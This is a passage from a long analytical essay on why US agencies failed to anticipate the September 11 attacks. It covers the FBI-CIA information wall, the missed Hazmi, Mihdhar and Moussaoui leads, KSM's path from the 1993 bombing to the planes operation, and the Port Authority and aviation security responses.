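- FBI agents came to believe that the rules also separated intelligence agents from criminal agents, even on the same squad. Bryant, whose 1998 plan depended on better use of intelligence, told agents that sharing too much could end their careers.
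- Many then assumed that criminal investigators could see no intelligence at all, including reports from the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) that had nothing to do with FISA.

Reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 each found that the sharing Reno had intended was not happening. The wall was therefore partly a legal restriction and partly the habits that had developed around it. The habits did more harm than the restriction in the case of Hazmi and Mihdhar, the two hijackers for whom Hambali had arranged lodging in Kuala Lumpur.

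### Hazmi and Mihdhar

In January 2000 the CIA watched Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the future September 11 hijackers, meet other al Qaeda members in Kuala Lumpur. It learned that Mihdhar had a US visa, but did not put him on the State Department's watchlist or tell the FBI. The two men flew to Los Angeles on 15 January. In March the CIA received a cable reporting Hazmi's flight, and nobody acted on it.

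Zegart attributes this to routine. The CIA had rarely needed to keep foreign terrorists out of the United States during the Cold War, so it had little training and no settled procedure for doing so. One employee told congressional investigators that keeping them out was "not incumbent" even on the bin Laden unit.

She also uses the case to answer the argument that the warnings were lost among thousands of others. CIA officers had recognized the Kuala Lumpur meeting as important, followed the men and briefed the heads of the CIA and FBI, but then lost track of the men. This is her most convincing reply, because the failure came after the difficult part of the work.

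Mihdhar went back to Yemen in June 2000. In January 2001 an informant identified another man photographed in Kuala Lumpur as Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing of the *Cole*. This linked Mihdhar to Khallad, but the 9/11 Commission found no sign that the CIA resumed the search for Mihdhar or told the FBI's *Cole* investigators about the link.

On 11 June, analysts from both agencies met those investigators in New York and showed them photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight, but the investigators did not ask him what he knew and he did not volunteer it. An FBI analyst had NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist site in the Middle East. She withheld them because they carried a warning against sharing them with criminal investigators without permission. Two days later Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to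 New York.

The agencies finally began to look for Mihdhar because a CIA officer working at the FBI asked a colleague to reread the old cables in her free time. On 21 August she found the cable about Hazmi and understood at once what it meant. Both men were on the watchlist three days later. FBI headquarters asked the New York office to find Mihdhar, but marked the request "routine", which gave the office 30 days to act.

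One of the *Cole* agents wanted to join the search. The headquarters analyst told him that the wall prevented it, and he replied angrily that "someday someone will die". She was wrong about the rules, because Mihdhar was wanted in connection with the *Cole* and the agent could have looked for him under the existing criminal case. The NSA had also approved the use of its information. The search went instead to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and he sent a request to Los Angeles on September 11.

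Hazmi and Mihdhar had been using their real names, and according to Zegart, a *Cole* investigator found Mihdhar's correct address within hours of the attacks. By then the FBI was making a far greater effort than it would for a routine lead. Still, the search cannot have been very difficult.

### Phoenix and Minneapolis

Around 10 July 2001, Kenneth Williams sent FBI headquarters and two agents in New York a memo about the number of men "of investigative interest" at aviation schools in Arizona. He suspected that bin Laden might be sending students to these schools. He proposed that the FBI list such schools, contact them, discuss his theory with other intelligence agencies, and seek authority to check applicants' visas.

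The FBI's New York office took no action on Williams's memo, and no manager at headquarters saw it before September 11. The FBI had interviewed staff at Murad's flight schools in 1995 and had looked again in 1998 at how terrorists might use flight training. The memo was the third time the subject had come up, but no analyst was responsible for connecting the three.

When FBI agent Kenneth Williams wrote the Phoenix memo in July 2001, he was worried about bombs on aircraft, not suicide pilots, so the memo predicted the attacks less closely than its later fame suggests. The 9/11 Commission thought that acting on it would not have exposed the plot, but might have made the FBI take Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student it investigated the next month, more seriously.

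That student was Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who began training on a Boeing 747 simulator in Minnesota on 13 August, although he knew little about flying. The Minneapolis office opened an investigation two days later. He had $32,000 in the bank that he could not plausibly explain, and the agent on the case concluded that he was an extremist preparing an attack. He had overstayed his visa, so immigration officers arrested him.

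The Minneapolis agents wanted to search Zacarias Moussaoui's laptop but doubted they had enough evidence for a criminal warrant. They sought a FISA warrant instead, which required connecting him to a foreign power. French officials linked him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but FBI headquarters did not consider that enough. A headquarters agent complained that Minneapolis was trying to get people "spun up". The Minneapolis supervisor said this was his intention, because he wanted to keep someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center.

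Tenet heard about the Moussaoui case on 23 August, but neither the FBI's acting director nor Watson did before the attacks. Two days after them, the British government passed on intelligence that Moussaoui had attended an al Qaeda camp. Ahmed Ressam, who was already cooperating with investigators, also recognised him from Afghanistan. The commission believed either piece of information would have settled the argument over the warrant.

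### Whether faster reform would have stopped the attacks

None of these leads was certain to expose the plot. The 9/11 Commission doubted that watchlisting Hazmi and Mihdhar would have been enough by itself, since neither was one of the pilots and al Qaeda had coped when other recruits failed to enter the country. It saw more promise in detaining them, which the FBI could have done for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case. Questioning them might have led to the other hijackers, and the arrests might have disrupted the plan, though by late August the agents would have needed luck as well as skill to succeed.

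Reform also had drawbacks that people in the 1990s remembered. In the 1970s, congressional inquiries led by Frank Church and Otis Pike revealed that the FBI had spied on political figures, including Martin Luther King, and had run a covert programme against domestic groups from 1956 to 1971. The share of Americans with a highly favourable view of the FBI fell from 84 to 37 per cent, and the bureau's Domestic Intelligence Division was closed. The attorney general issued guidelines in 1976 to limit domestic spying, and Congress passed FISA two years later. A later attorney general loosened the guidelines in 1983, but still had to consider the risk that agents would investigate people for their beliefs, especially when the suspects belonged to a religious group.

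Many Americans still distrusted federal power when Freeh took over the FBI. In 1993 an FBI assault on a religious sect's compound in Waco, Texas, ended in a fire and about 80 deaths. In an April 1995 Gallup poll, 39 per cent of Americans said they feared that the federal government was an immediate threat to their liberties. A director who had proposed watching mosques to prevent crimes would have met serious and reasonable opposition.

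The history explains why officials were cautious, but it excuses only some of the failures. Whether the FBI could get a warrant in the Moussaoui case did depend on a legal protection. But the law already allowed the *Cole* agent to join the search for Mihdhar, and officials could have read Williams's memo without infringing any civil liberty.

A harder problem for Zegart is that evidence of slow change does not establish which changes the agencies needed. Nine of the twelve studies she reviewed called for more human sources, but in 2000 and 2001 the agencies already had the key facts about Hazmi and Mihdhar. Moving hundreds of agents from drugs to terrorism, as the 1998 plan implied, would not have helped the experienced agents in New York whom the wall shut out. The many proposals for better coordination fit the evidence much better, although Posner, who preferred competing agencies, would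 have resisted centralising the agencies.

The arrest of Ressam in December 1999 raises the same difficulty. Clarke and Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, attributed the government's success that winter to constant attention from senior officials. Zegart points out that Diana Dean, the customs inspector who stopped Ressam, was under no special alert and relied on her training and experience. Zegart's reply to Clarke and Berger is fair, but it also means an officer in an agency with no new counterterrorism role caught a bomber by doing her ordinary job well.

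The agencies were still slow to change after September 11. FBI director Robert Mueller had public support, money and a sense of urgency, but in 2005 he had to tell Congress that a new electronic case system had cost $170 million and did not work. Amy Zegart wrote in 2007 that the worst deficiencies remained. By then the country had gone more than five years without another attack on that scale, so these deficiencies made a disaster easier but not inevitable.

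In *Erik Dahl reviews Amy Zegart, Spying Blind* (2022), Dahl, another scholar of intelligence failures, calls Zegart's book the most comprehensive academic study of the subject, but notes that not all experts accept organisation as the main cause. He contrasts the organisational explanation with the failure of imagination described by the 9/11 Commission. The two accounts are closer than that suggests, because the Commission also called the missed leads symptoms of a "broader inability to adapt". They also depend on each other, since Williams's memo had to reach an official who had a reason to think that flight students mattered, such as one who had imagined a suicide pilot.

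Some of the necessary changes were far smaller than the transformation Zegart had in mind. The Justice Department could have corrected the misreading of the 1995 procedures with a clear instruction, whereas replacing the FBI's computers or promotion system would have taken years. Three reviews had already found that agents and prosecutors were not sharing information as they should.

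## The view that the 1993 bombing gave little warning of 2001

Better sharing between agencies would have helped only if they could have learned something useful from the earlier plots, and sceptics doubt that they could. They argue that the connection between the two attacks through Yousef's uncle is clear in hindsight, but that nobody investigating the bombing in 1993 could have used it to foresee the attacks of 2001.

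### How little the two attacks shared

Even the 9/11 Commission calls KSM's part in the bombing a "cameo role". He wired $660 to Salameh for a plot that cost less than $10,000. He said most of his calls with Yousef that autumn were social. Yousef talked once or twice about mixing explosives but, by KSM's account, never told him the target. The FBI had a report on the transfer by 20 March 1993, less than four weeks after the explosion, but at that point the report was evidence only that a man in Qatar had sent one of the bombers a small sum.

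The bombers had no clear tie to al Qaeda either. KSM told his interrogators that Yousef never joined it and never met bin Laden. The 9/11 Commission counts both men among the "rootless but experienced operatives" who travelled the world in the early 1990s and joined projects linked to bin Laden, Abdel Rahman or their associates. It calls bin Laden's involvement in the bombing and in the Bojinka plot "at best cloudy". As of 2002, the FBI had still not linked bin Laden directly to the bombing, according to the Joint Inquiry's narrative, *The Attacks of September 11, 2001*. KSM apparently began working with al Qaeda only after the embassy bombings of August 1998.

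None of the nineteen hijackers had taken part in the 1993 bombing. At the time, Mohamed Atta, who flew the first airliner into the towers, was a student in Hamburg, and Marwan al-Shehhi, who flew the second, was about 14. Al Qaeda recruited them in Afghanistan at the end of 1999, when they were hoping to fight in Chechnya. The September 11 attacks cost between $400,000 and $500,000, at least forty times as much as the van bomb. They also depended on training camps, a safe haven and men willing to die, whereas Yousef's helpers had meant to survive.

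Even an analyst who took KSM seriously would have drawn up a long list of possible attacks from his record, with suicide pilots as one entry. The 9/11 Commission lists car bombs, assassinations, the bombing and hijacking of aircraft, and the poisoning of reservoirs among his ideas. While managing the planes operation, he also discussed attacks in Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and the Maldives with Mohammed Atef, bin Laden's chief of operations. In the summer of 2001 he suggested that a Saudi air force pilot take a fighter jet and attack the Israeli city of Eilat, but bin Laden told him to finish the American operation first.

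### Signals and noise

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter made the classic argument of this kind in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of what American officials knew before the Japanese attack of December 1941. She distinguished signals, which are evidence of what an enemy intends, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or contradictory evidence around them. The officials had plenty of signals. That autumn, for example, they decoded a message in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships were in each. But Japanese consulates were also reporting on ships in other ports, and much of the evidence pointed to an attack on Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union. The messages that mattered became easy to pick out only after the attack.

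Attacks in the mid-1990s also pointed to other threats. In November 1995 a car bomb killed five Americans at a Saudi-American training centre in Riyadh. In June 1996 a truck bomb killed 19 at Khobar Towers, an attack the 9/11 Commission attributes mainly to Saudi Hezbollah, a group with Iranian support. That summer, when KSM took his proposal to bin Laden, an analyst had good reason to think that the next attack to kill many Americans would be a vehicle bombing in the Gulf.

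Richard Betts, an American political scientist, went further in "Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable" (1978). He argued that evidence about an enemy is usually ambiguous, so analysts hedge their judgements, and that the reforms made after each disaster fade as people forget it. The reforms can also cause new problems. An agency that assumes the worst about every threat spends too much and raises so many alarms that officials stop listening, while one that tries to avoid false alarms will eventually miss a real attack. If Betts is right, reorganising the government around the 1993 bombing would have made it better at stopping some attacks and worse at noticing others.

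Paul Pillar, a CIA analyst, warned in a 2001 book against building counterterrorism around catastrophic attacks. He also argued that intelligence agencies will seldom uncover a particular plot, because terrorist groups are small, secretive and suspicious of outsiders. In a 2006 article about the 9/11 Commission, he complained that its report gave too little attention to the CIA's earlier strategic warning about bin Laden. On this view, the government lacked only the details of the attack, and no study of the 1993 bombing could have supplied them. Richard Clarke conceded that the attacks would have happened even if the government had taken all his advice in January 2001.

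These are strong arguments against expecting anyone to have predicted the planes operation, but weaker ones against expecting the people behind the 1993 bombing to try again. The officials Wohlstetter described had to pick out a few messages from a great many, but investigators already knew what Yousef's group had done and had evidence of it from two countries. Betts's problem of false alarms arises when an agency keeps warning of particular attacks, and assigning one analyst to study KSM would not have caused it. Pillar's defence of the CIA's warnings may be fair for those about bin Laden, but the agency's finished reports left KSM out in the three years before the attacks.

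### From the van bomb to the planes operation

According to KSM, he began to think about attacking the United States when Yousef returned to Pakistan after the bombing. The two men discussed what drove the American economy and chose New York as the main target, with California as another. KSM also concluded that explosives could be problematic. The van bomb had gone off as intended, but both towers had survived. In the Bojinka plot, they still used explosives but put them on airliners, where a small bomb could kill hundreds of people. By 1995, KSM claimed, they were wondering whether to use the aircraft themselves as weapons. If his account is true, each plan corrected a weakness in the previous one.

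Yousef's arrest did not stop his uncle, KSM. In 1995 KSM travelled to Sudan, Yemen, Malaysia and Brazil. In Sudan he tried and failed to see bin Laden, but he met Atef, who arranged for him to meet bin Laden at Tora Bora the next year. KSM and bin Laden had fought together against the Soviet army in 1987 but had not seen each other since 1989. American officials saw Yousef as a bomber who had failed to bring down the towers and was now in a New York jail, but his name could still help KSM in Afghanistan. KSM acknowledged to his interrogators that bin Laden had probably agreed to the meeting because of Yousef's fame, although he played this down in a later session.

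KSM says he proposed to Bin Laden that they hijack ten airliners. Nine would crash into targets on both coasts, including those al Qaeda hit in 2001, CIA and FBI headquarters, nuclear power stations, and the tallest buildings in California and Washington state. KSM would land the tenth himself, kill every man on board and make a speech attacking American support for Israel, the Philippines and repressive Arab governments. The 9/11 Commission described this as "theater", with KSM as "the self-cast star". Bin Laden was not convinced that the plan was practical. He asked KSM to join al Qaeda and move to Afghanistan, but KSM refused because he wanted to stay independent.

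Bin Laden's men may already have been thinking about aircraft. Two weeks after the September 11 attacks, American intelligence received a report describing a study that Atef had reportedly made while al Qaeda was still in Sudan. In it, he rejected ordinary hijackings because al Qaeda had no friendly country in which to land and bargain over hostages, and he considered blowing up airliners in flight. The 9/11 Commission was not certain that the study existed. If it did, al Qaeda had independently reached something like the Bojinka plot by 1996, but had not yet thought of crashing airliners into buildings.

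KSM spent much of 1997 and early 1998 travelling between Pakistan and Afghanistan, where he helped bin Laden's lieutenants with computers and media projects. The embassy bombings convinced him that bin Laden was serious about attacking the United States. Bin Laden approved the planes operation some months later, apparently at Atef's urging, and called KSM to Kandahar in March or April 1999 to tell him. The three men dropped the speech from the plan and drew up a list of targets. According to KSM, bin Laden wanted to destroy the White House and the Pentagon, KSM wanted to hit the World Trade Center, and all three wanted to hit the Capitol.

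KSM then revived the Bojinka plot in a new form. Bin Laden had chosen two Saudis, Hazmi and Mihdhar, and two Yemenis for the operation, but KSM realised that Yemenis would have trouble getting American visas, so he divided the plan. The Saudis would go to the United States for the crashes there. The Yemenis would hijack American airliners on Pacific routes and blow them up in flight at about the same time, perhaps with bombs hidden in their shoes. They would not need flight training, but unlike Yousef's bombers, they would have to die in the attack.

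One of the Yemenis was Khallad, who also worked on the *Cole* bombing. Around New Year 2000 he flew from Bangkok to Hong Kong on an American airliner with a box cutter in his toiletries bag. Security staff opened the bag before his return flight, glanced at the contents and let him through. Bin Laden cancelled the Asian half that spring because it seemed too difficult to coordinate with the attacks in the United States. By then the fire in Manila was five years past, and most of the original bombers had been in prison for nearly as long.

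In 2002 George Tenet told the Joint Inquiry that KSM was "a common thread" connecting the 1993 bombing with September 11. KSM did link the two attacks, but the connection was less continuous than the phrase implies. At the time of the bombing, it consisted of numerous telephone calls and one small bank transfer. It became substantial only in 1994, when KSM helped to plan the Bojinka plot, and it did not involve al Qaeda until several years after that.

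The Joint Inquiry also listed connections to bin Laden that did not involve KSM. The al-Kifah refugee office in Brooklyn, which bin Laden's recruiting bureau had helped set up in the 1980s, recruited some of the 1993 bombers and sent men to training camps in Afghanistan. The alleged financier of the Bojinka plot, Mohamed Jamal Khalifah, was bin Laden's brother-in-law. The 9/11 Commission thought it would be as misleading to ignore such connections as to label these early plots al Qaeda operations too readily. Bin Laden evidently knew people around the plotters long before he had any proven part in their plans.

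### How far to trust the prisoners

Most of the story after 1995 comes from prisoners in secret CIA custody. The 9/11 Commission could not control whether, when or how the interrogators asked its questions. When it requested more access, officials replied that this might disrupt the interrogations. The sessions the commission cites for the 1996 meeting took place between July 2003 and February 2004, some months after the CIA had waterboarded KSM, who was still in the agency's custody. A prisoner in that position may say what he thinks his questioners want to hear, and the commissioners had no way to tell when he did.

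KSM also had his own reasons to lie. Before his capture he told Yosri Fouda, a reporter for Al Jazeera, that an al Qaeda "reconnaissance committee" had picked thirty targets in the United States. He later admitted inventing this to make the operation look bigger. He gave his interrogators inconsistent dates for bin Laden's approval of the plan. He also claimed that he and Yousef had been among the first to call for attacks on the United States, at a time when bin Laden wanted to limit the confrontation to places like Somalia. The 9/11 Commission thought he was probably exaggerating his own importance.

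The accounts conflict most seriously over what KSM proposed in 1996. KSM said he offered a huge plan, which al Qaeda later scaled down. Abu Zubaydah, another prisoner, said that KSM had offered a small plan and that bin Laden told him to enlarge it, asking why he would use an axe when he could use a bulldozer. Khallad suggested something similar, but neither man claimed to have been at the meeting. Before KSM's capture, Tenet had told the Joint Inquiry that KSM proposed attacking the World Trade Center with small aircraft full of explosives, and that bin Laden reportedly suggested larger planes.

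If Tenet's version is correct, KSM still relied on explosives in 1996, and his claim about what he learned from the van bomb may have been a boast. The idea of using an airliner would then have come as much from bin Laden as from KSM. But in all the accounts, KSM brought bin Laden a plan to attack the United States with aircraft, and in Tenet's version, which does not rely on KSM's interrogation, the target was the World Trade Center.

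The evidence for the whole sequence is therefore uneven:

| Step | Main evidence | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| KSM sends Salameh $660 in November 1992 | An FBI report of March 1993 | Strong, and ten years older than his capture |
| KSM helps to prepare the Bojinka plot in 1994 | The Manila investigation and his indictment of January 1996 | Strong on his involvement, weaker on the details |
| He concludes that explosives are problematic | His own statement of July 2003 | Weak |
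| He proposes an attack with aircraft in 1996 | KSM, with different versions from Tenet and Abu Zubaydah | Fair on the proposal, weak on its contents |
| Bin Laden approves the plan by the spring of 1999 | KSM, and State Department records that Khallad, Hazmi and Mihdhar sought visas that April | Fair, since the dates fit but do not prove a decision |
| Al Qaeda plans to blow up airliners over Asia | KSM and Khallad | Fair, though Khallad contradicted himself on the number of aircraft |

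The two earliest steps have the best evidence, and American investigators knew about both by the beginning of 1996. Historians can use the later steps to trace how the plan developed, but nobody in the United States could have used them as a warning at the time.

### The theory that Iraq sent Yousef

Laurie Mylroie, an American political scientist who wrote about Iraq, thought that investigators had misunderstood the bombing. In "The World Trade Center Bomb," published in *The National Interest* in the winter of 1995–96, she argued that Yousef might be an Iraqi agent rather than a Muslim militant. He had entered the United States on an Iraqi passport, and she believed that Iraqi intelligence had given him the identity of Abdul Basit, a man who had lived in Kuwait. She returned to the theory in the *Middle East Intelligence Bulletin* (2001) three months before September 11. In her view, Iraq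 had directed the bombing and left local militants behind to take the blame.

The theory reached senior officials, including Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, who cited it in a memo to his superior, Donald Rumsfeld, days after September 11. He wrote that even a 10 per cent chance of Iraqi involvement in the attacks would justify giving "maximum priority" to eliminating the threat. According to Fox News' *Qaeda Ties to Iran, Iraq Still Murky*, the 9/11 Commission found no credible evidence that Yousef worked for Iraq. Bin Laden met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Sudan in late 1994 or early 1995, and reportedly asked for weapons and space for training camps, but the Commission found no evidence that Iraq responded.

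KSM's interrogation, for what it is worth, also counts against Mylroie. He said Yousef had once asked him to send a passport in Yousef's true name, Abdul Basit. It is hard to see why an agent of Iraqi intelligence would have needed to ask his uncle for money. Mylroie was right to insist that someone should find out who was behind the four men convicted in 1994. But she assumed that a plot on this scale needed a government to direct it, an assumption that would have drawn attention away from a handful of men who could continue without one.

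### The attack on USS *The Sullivans*

Al Qaeda's persistence after a failure is much easier to see in an attempted attack that the United States did not notice. In late 1998 Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, a Saudi member of the group, proposed attacking an American ship off Yemen. He could not find a suitable one along the western coast, so bin Laden reportedly told him to try the port of Aden in the south. In January 2000 his men set out in a small boat to bomb the destroyer USS *The Sullivans* there, but the boat was overloaded with explosives and sank on the way.

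The plotters kept going, and within days two of them took money from Yemen to Khallad in Bangkok. He had just arrived from Kuala Lumpur with Hazmi and Mihdhar, whom the CIA had been trying to follow. Investigators later told the Joint Inquiry that the group reused the boat when it attacked the *Cole* in the same port on 12 October. American officials learned of the January attempt only that November, from a suspect's interrogation, according to *The USS Cole* (2015), a blog essay on the case.

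In this case almost everything carried over from the failed attack to the successful one, including the leader, the port, the method and the boat. Nobody in the United States could have learned from the first attempt, because nobody there knew about it. By contrast, the 1993 bombing had left a crater under the World Trade Center, and Yousef had told investigators what he had meant to do. From November 2000, about ten months before the September 11 attacks, officials also knew that bin Laden's men had returned to Aden after a failure. That was a good reason to look again at other targets that their associates had failed to destroy.

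### What an analyst could have seen by 1996

A failed attack can leave behind people who want to try again, a shared aim, a target they still want to hit and a method they still trust. The sceptics' case is much stronger for some of these than for others. The fairest test is to imagine an analyst in the summer of 1996 with access to both FBI and CIA files, which few people had.

The people were the easiest to identify. The analyst would have known that KSM had sent money to one of the 1993 bombers, that a grand jury had indicted him over the Bojinka plot, and that he had escaped from Qatar in January. The analyst could not have learned from the files that KSM was about to meet bin Laden, but could have identified him as the most important person still free who had a connection to both plots. FBI agents kept looking for him. The 9/11 Commission mentions a New York agent who had spent considerable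 time searching for him in Malaysia. In August 2001 that agent received a copy of the request to find Mihdhar, but was given no indication that the two cases were connected.

The aim was also clear by then. Yousef's group had tried to kill thousands of Americans twice in two years, and the letters from both plots gave American support for Israel as the reason. According to the 9/11 Commission, the intelligence agencies recognised this aim in their July 1995 estimate and expected the danger of attacks inside the United States to grow over the next several years. Yousef had told investigators his motives himself, so the analyst would not have needed to guess at them or rely on a secret source.

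Analysts could identify the target only in general terms. The estimate's list of likely targets, which included Wall Street and civil aviation, looks accurate in hindsight, but it was broad. Yousef had said that the towers would have fallen if he had had more money, so a cautious analyst would have kept them on the list. But there was no sign in 1996 that anyone was planning to attack them again. KSM's claim that he and Yousef had discussed the towers in 1995 comes from an interrogation in February 2004.

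The sceptics are right about method. Within two years Yousef and his associates had moved from a van bomb to bombs on airliners, and they had also considered cargo planes and assassination. A bomb expert would have looked for similarities between their devices, and there were some. In 1995, while KSM was in Bosnia, a bomb exploded at a police station in neighbouring Croatia, and the 9/11 Commission notes that its timer, a modified Casio watch, resembled those from Manila. This was a useful clue to the bomb-makers, but it would have led the analyst away from the planes operation, in which the hijackers used no bombs. Murad's remark about flying into CIA headquarters was the only hint of what was coming. The analyst could have inferred at most from such a varied record that these men changed their methods readily, and that precautions against another van bomb would not be enough.

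## What a different response after 1993 could have changed

The four explanations give different reasons why officials did not prepare for another attack by the people behind the 1993 bombing, but each leaves open whether officials who read the bombing differently would have stopped the September 11 attacks or made them less deadly. Part of the answer comes from the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the World Trade Center and made many changes after 1993.

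### What the Port Authority learned

The van bomb knocked out the towers' power, emergency lighting and public-address system, and smoke filled the dark stairwells. Evacuating the towers took more than four hours, according to *Heroism and Horror*, the 9/11 Commission report's chapter on the emergency response. The last people in stalled lifts got out after about eight hours, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which investigated the towers' collapse. The blast itself injured only 15 of the 1,042 people hurt. Smoke caused most of the other injuries, so much of the harm came from the difficulty of getting out.

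The Port Authority spent an initial $100 million on improvements, and NIST puts the total, including repairs, at $250 million. Workers marked the handrails and stair treads with paint that glows in the dark and connected the stairwell lights to several power sources. They installed a new fire alarm system, with a command desk in each lobby. Every floor had civilian fire wardens with torches and whistles, and staff held fire drills at least twice a year. The Port Authority also closed the garage to the public, as its security planners had advised in 1985, when they described how someone could leave a car bomb there.

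On September 11, most people who could walk down and had a clear route left the towers in under an hour. NIST estimates that about 17,400 people were inside when the first plane hit and that about 2,150 of them died. Of the dead, only 107 in the North Tower and 11 in the South Tower had been below the floors that the planes struck. *Columns Likely Failed First in Terrorist-Triggered WTC Fires* (2004), an article in the construction magazine ENR on NIST's interim findings, reports that more than 99 per cent of people below the impact floors survived.

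The towers were much emptier in 2001 than in 1993, which makes the comparison between the two evacuations less impressive. NIST estimates that about 50,000 people left the towers in 1993, nearly three times as many as were there in 2001. Using computer models, it also estimates that a tower full of workers and visitors would take roughly two hours to clear even without damage, while one with 8,800 people, about the number in each tower on September 11, would take 52 to 71 minutes. If each tower had held its full 19,800 workers that morning, about 14,000 people would have been unable to get out.

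Many people in the South Tower also saved themselves by leaving early. About three-quarters of those above the 78th floor got below the impact zone in the 16 minutes between the two crashes, although an announcement had told people to return to their offices. Still, some survivors credited the glowing strips with saving their lives, and others relied on what they had learned in drills. The changes after 1993 helped, but nobody can say how many lives they saved.

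The stair lighting and evacuation drills helped because people need lit stairs and a practised routine whatever the cause of the emergency. Closing the garage could help only against another vehicle bomb. The evacuation plan assumed that people would have a way down. The drills never took anyone into the stairwells, and the Port Authority acknowledged that it had no procedure for rescuing people above a fire. The plane that hit the North Tower destroyed all three stairwells in the impact zone, and no one above the 91st floor escaped.

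Police helicopters lifted a few people off the roofs after the 1993 bombing, which left some occupants with the mistaken impression that rooftop rescue was part of the evacuation plan. On September 11, people on the upper floors of the South Tower lost time climbing towards locked roof doors while one stairwell was still passable.

The Port Authority's emergency manual for 2001 included chapters on bomb threats, floods, gas leaks and political demonstrations, but it did not specifically cover an aircraft crash. In 1945 an army bomber had flown into New York's Empire State Building and killed 14 people, and the investigators recognised that such a crash could make the stairs unusable for everyone above it. The city does not seem to have expected another attack on the World Trade Center either. Its Office of Emergency Management, which Mayor Rudolph Giuliani created in 1996, had its headquarters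 on the 23rd floor of 7 World Trade Center, with no backup site.

### Looking for bombs on aircraft

Aviation officials also prepared for the method they had seen most recently, which was bombs in aircraft. Gore's commission of 1996–97 had concentrated on that danger, and airlines' treatment of suspicious passengers was still based on it in 2001. When a computer system called CAPPS selected a passenger for extra security measures, the airline only kept his checked bags off the plane until he had boarded or, in one hijacker's case, screened his bag for explosives.

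According to the 9/11 Commission, CAPPS picked out eight of the nineteen hijackers, including Mohamed Atta, and an airline agent at Washington's Dulles airport picked out two more, so more than half attracted attention before they boarded. Holding back a bag until its owner is on the plane is a sensible precaution against someone like Yousef, who planted his bomb and got off at the next stop, but it does nothing against a man who intends to die on the flight.

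The checkpoints were little better. Screeners set the metal detectors to find objects containing at least as much metal as a small handgun. At Dulles, Nawaf al-Hazmi set off two detectors, and a screener passed a hand wand over him and tested his shoulder bag for explosives. Security video shows something clipped to his back pocket, but the screener let him through without finding out what had triggered the alarms. Gore's commission had already complained of lax screening, so there was reason to improve it even if no one foresaw a suicide hijacking.

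### Seizing KSM in Qatar

When KSM escaped from Qatar in January 1996, bin Laden was still in Sudan and had not yet heard KSM's proposal for what became the September 11 attacks. If a Qatari official warned KSM, the obvious remedy was to tell fewer people in Qatar, or none, about the plan to capture him.

The law did not prevent this. According to the 9/11 Commission, Congress had authorised the FBI in 1989 to make arrests abroad without the host country's consent. But agents would have needed to find KSM and get him out of a country where at least one official was apparently prepared to protect him. Such an operation could have caused a serious quarrel with a Gulf state, so in practice the President would have had to make the decision.

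A different reading of 1993 could have influenced that decision. The President had little reason to offend Qatar over one more man wanted for a failed plot, but the risk would have been easier to justify if officials had seen KSM as the partner, still at large, of a man who had tried twice in two years to kill thousands of Americans. They could have seen him that way in January 1996 without knowing anything about the planes operation.

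It is less clear whether a raid would have succeeded. The agents who seized Yousef the year before had a tip and help from local authorities, and the CIA's attempts to seize KSM in Qatar all failed. With secrecy and the President's backing, the chances might have been about even, although that is a guess.

KSM's arrest would probably have prevented the planes operation in the form it took, since he proposed and managed it. But al Qaeda might have developed a similar plan without him, especially if Atef was already studying attacks on aircraft. It attacked the embassies and the *Cole* under other leaders, so it would still have been dangerous with KSM in prison.

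### Cockpit doors and crew instructions

The FAA could have told crews to stop cooperating with hijackers and required the stronger cockpit doors that the 9/11 Commission later suggested. Airlines would have objected to the cost of the doors, but the FAA had the power to overrule them, and new instructions for crews would have cost far less.

Some evidence suggests that a locked door would have been a serious obstacle. Ramzi Binalshibh, who passed messages between Atta and KSM, told interrogators that Atta expected to enter the cockpit 10 to 15 minutes after take-off, when the crew usually opened the door for the first time. He said Atta had no firm plan for a locked door, only vague ideas about taking a hostage or claiming to have a bomb, and did not think breaking it down was practical. Binalshibh was in CIA custody when he said this, so his account deserves the same caution as KSM's statements.

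Atta's idea of taking a hostage shows why the door alone was not enough. The pilots would have had to keep it shut while hijackers threatened or killed people in the cabin, and they had been trained to do the opposite. On United Flight 93, passengers learned by telephone that other hijacked planes had hit buildings. They attacked the hijackers because they knew the hijackers were not going to land and negotiate, and the aircraft crashed in Pennsylvania before it could reach Washington.

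After the September 11 attacks, with the public and Congress demanding action, the FAA gave airlines until April 2003 to install stronger cockpit doors. At that pace, the FAA would have had to issue the order by about the spring of 2000 for airlines to finish by September 2001. Crews could have received new instructions within months.

Officials were discussing hijackings about two years before the September 11 attacks. In August 1999, FAA analysts described a suicide hijacking but thought it unlikely. That autumn, EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed off Massachusetts, most plausibly because one of its pilots deliberately flew it into the sea. A few months later, Richard Clarke held a meeting of the White House's Counterterrorism Security Group largely about a possible al Qaeda hijacking. None of this led to a new rule for cockpits. The 9/11 Commission accuses agencies of "defining away the hardest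 part of their job", which often meant assuming that the remedy would be too expensive or disruptive.

Stronger cockpit doors would also have had drawbacks. EgyptAir 990 was a warning that they can protect a pilot who wants to crash. Al Qaeda might have gone back to the idea of bombing airliners, which it had once planned to do over the Pacific. But a bomb on an airliner would have killed hundreds of people, far fewer than died when the towers collapsed.

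The case for spending money on cockpit doors is only weakly linked to the 1993 bombing. Yousef's move from bombing a garage to targeting airliners was a reason to examine aviation security, but nothing in the 1993 attack suggested that the cockpit was a target. The door would have become an obvious priority only if an official had treated Murad's remark in Manila as a possible next step for the group and then worked out what a suicide pilot would need.

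### The Afghan camps

The evidence from 1993 pointed towards the training camps. Ajaj's papers had led investigators to Khaldan, so anyone trying to work out where the next group of bombers might come from could have started there.

A case for attacking bin Laden's part of this network emerged later, in 1996 and 1997, when intelligence agencies learned more about his organisation, including its role in attacks on American forces in Yemen in 1992 and Somalia in 1993. The 9/11 Commission considers this the first reasonable opportunity to mobilise the United States against al Qaeda and its Afghan refuge. The other opportunities came after the embassy bombings of 1998, the arrests of late 1999 and the attack on the *Cole*.

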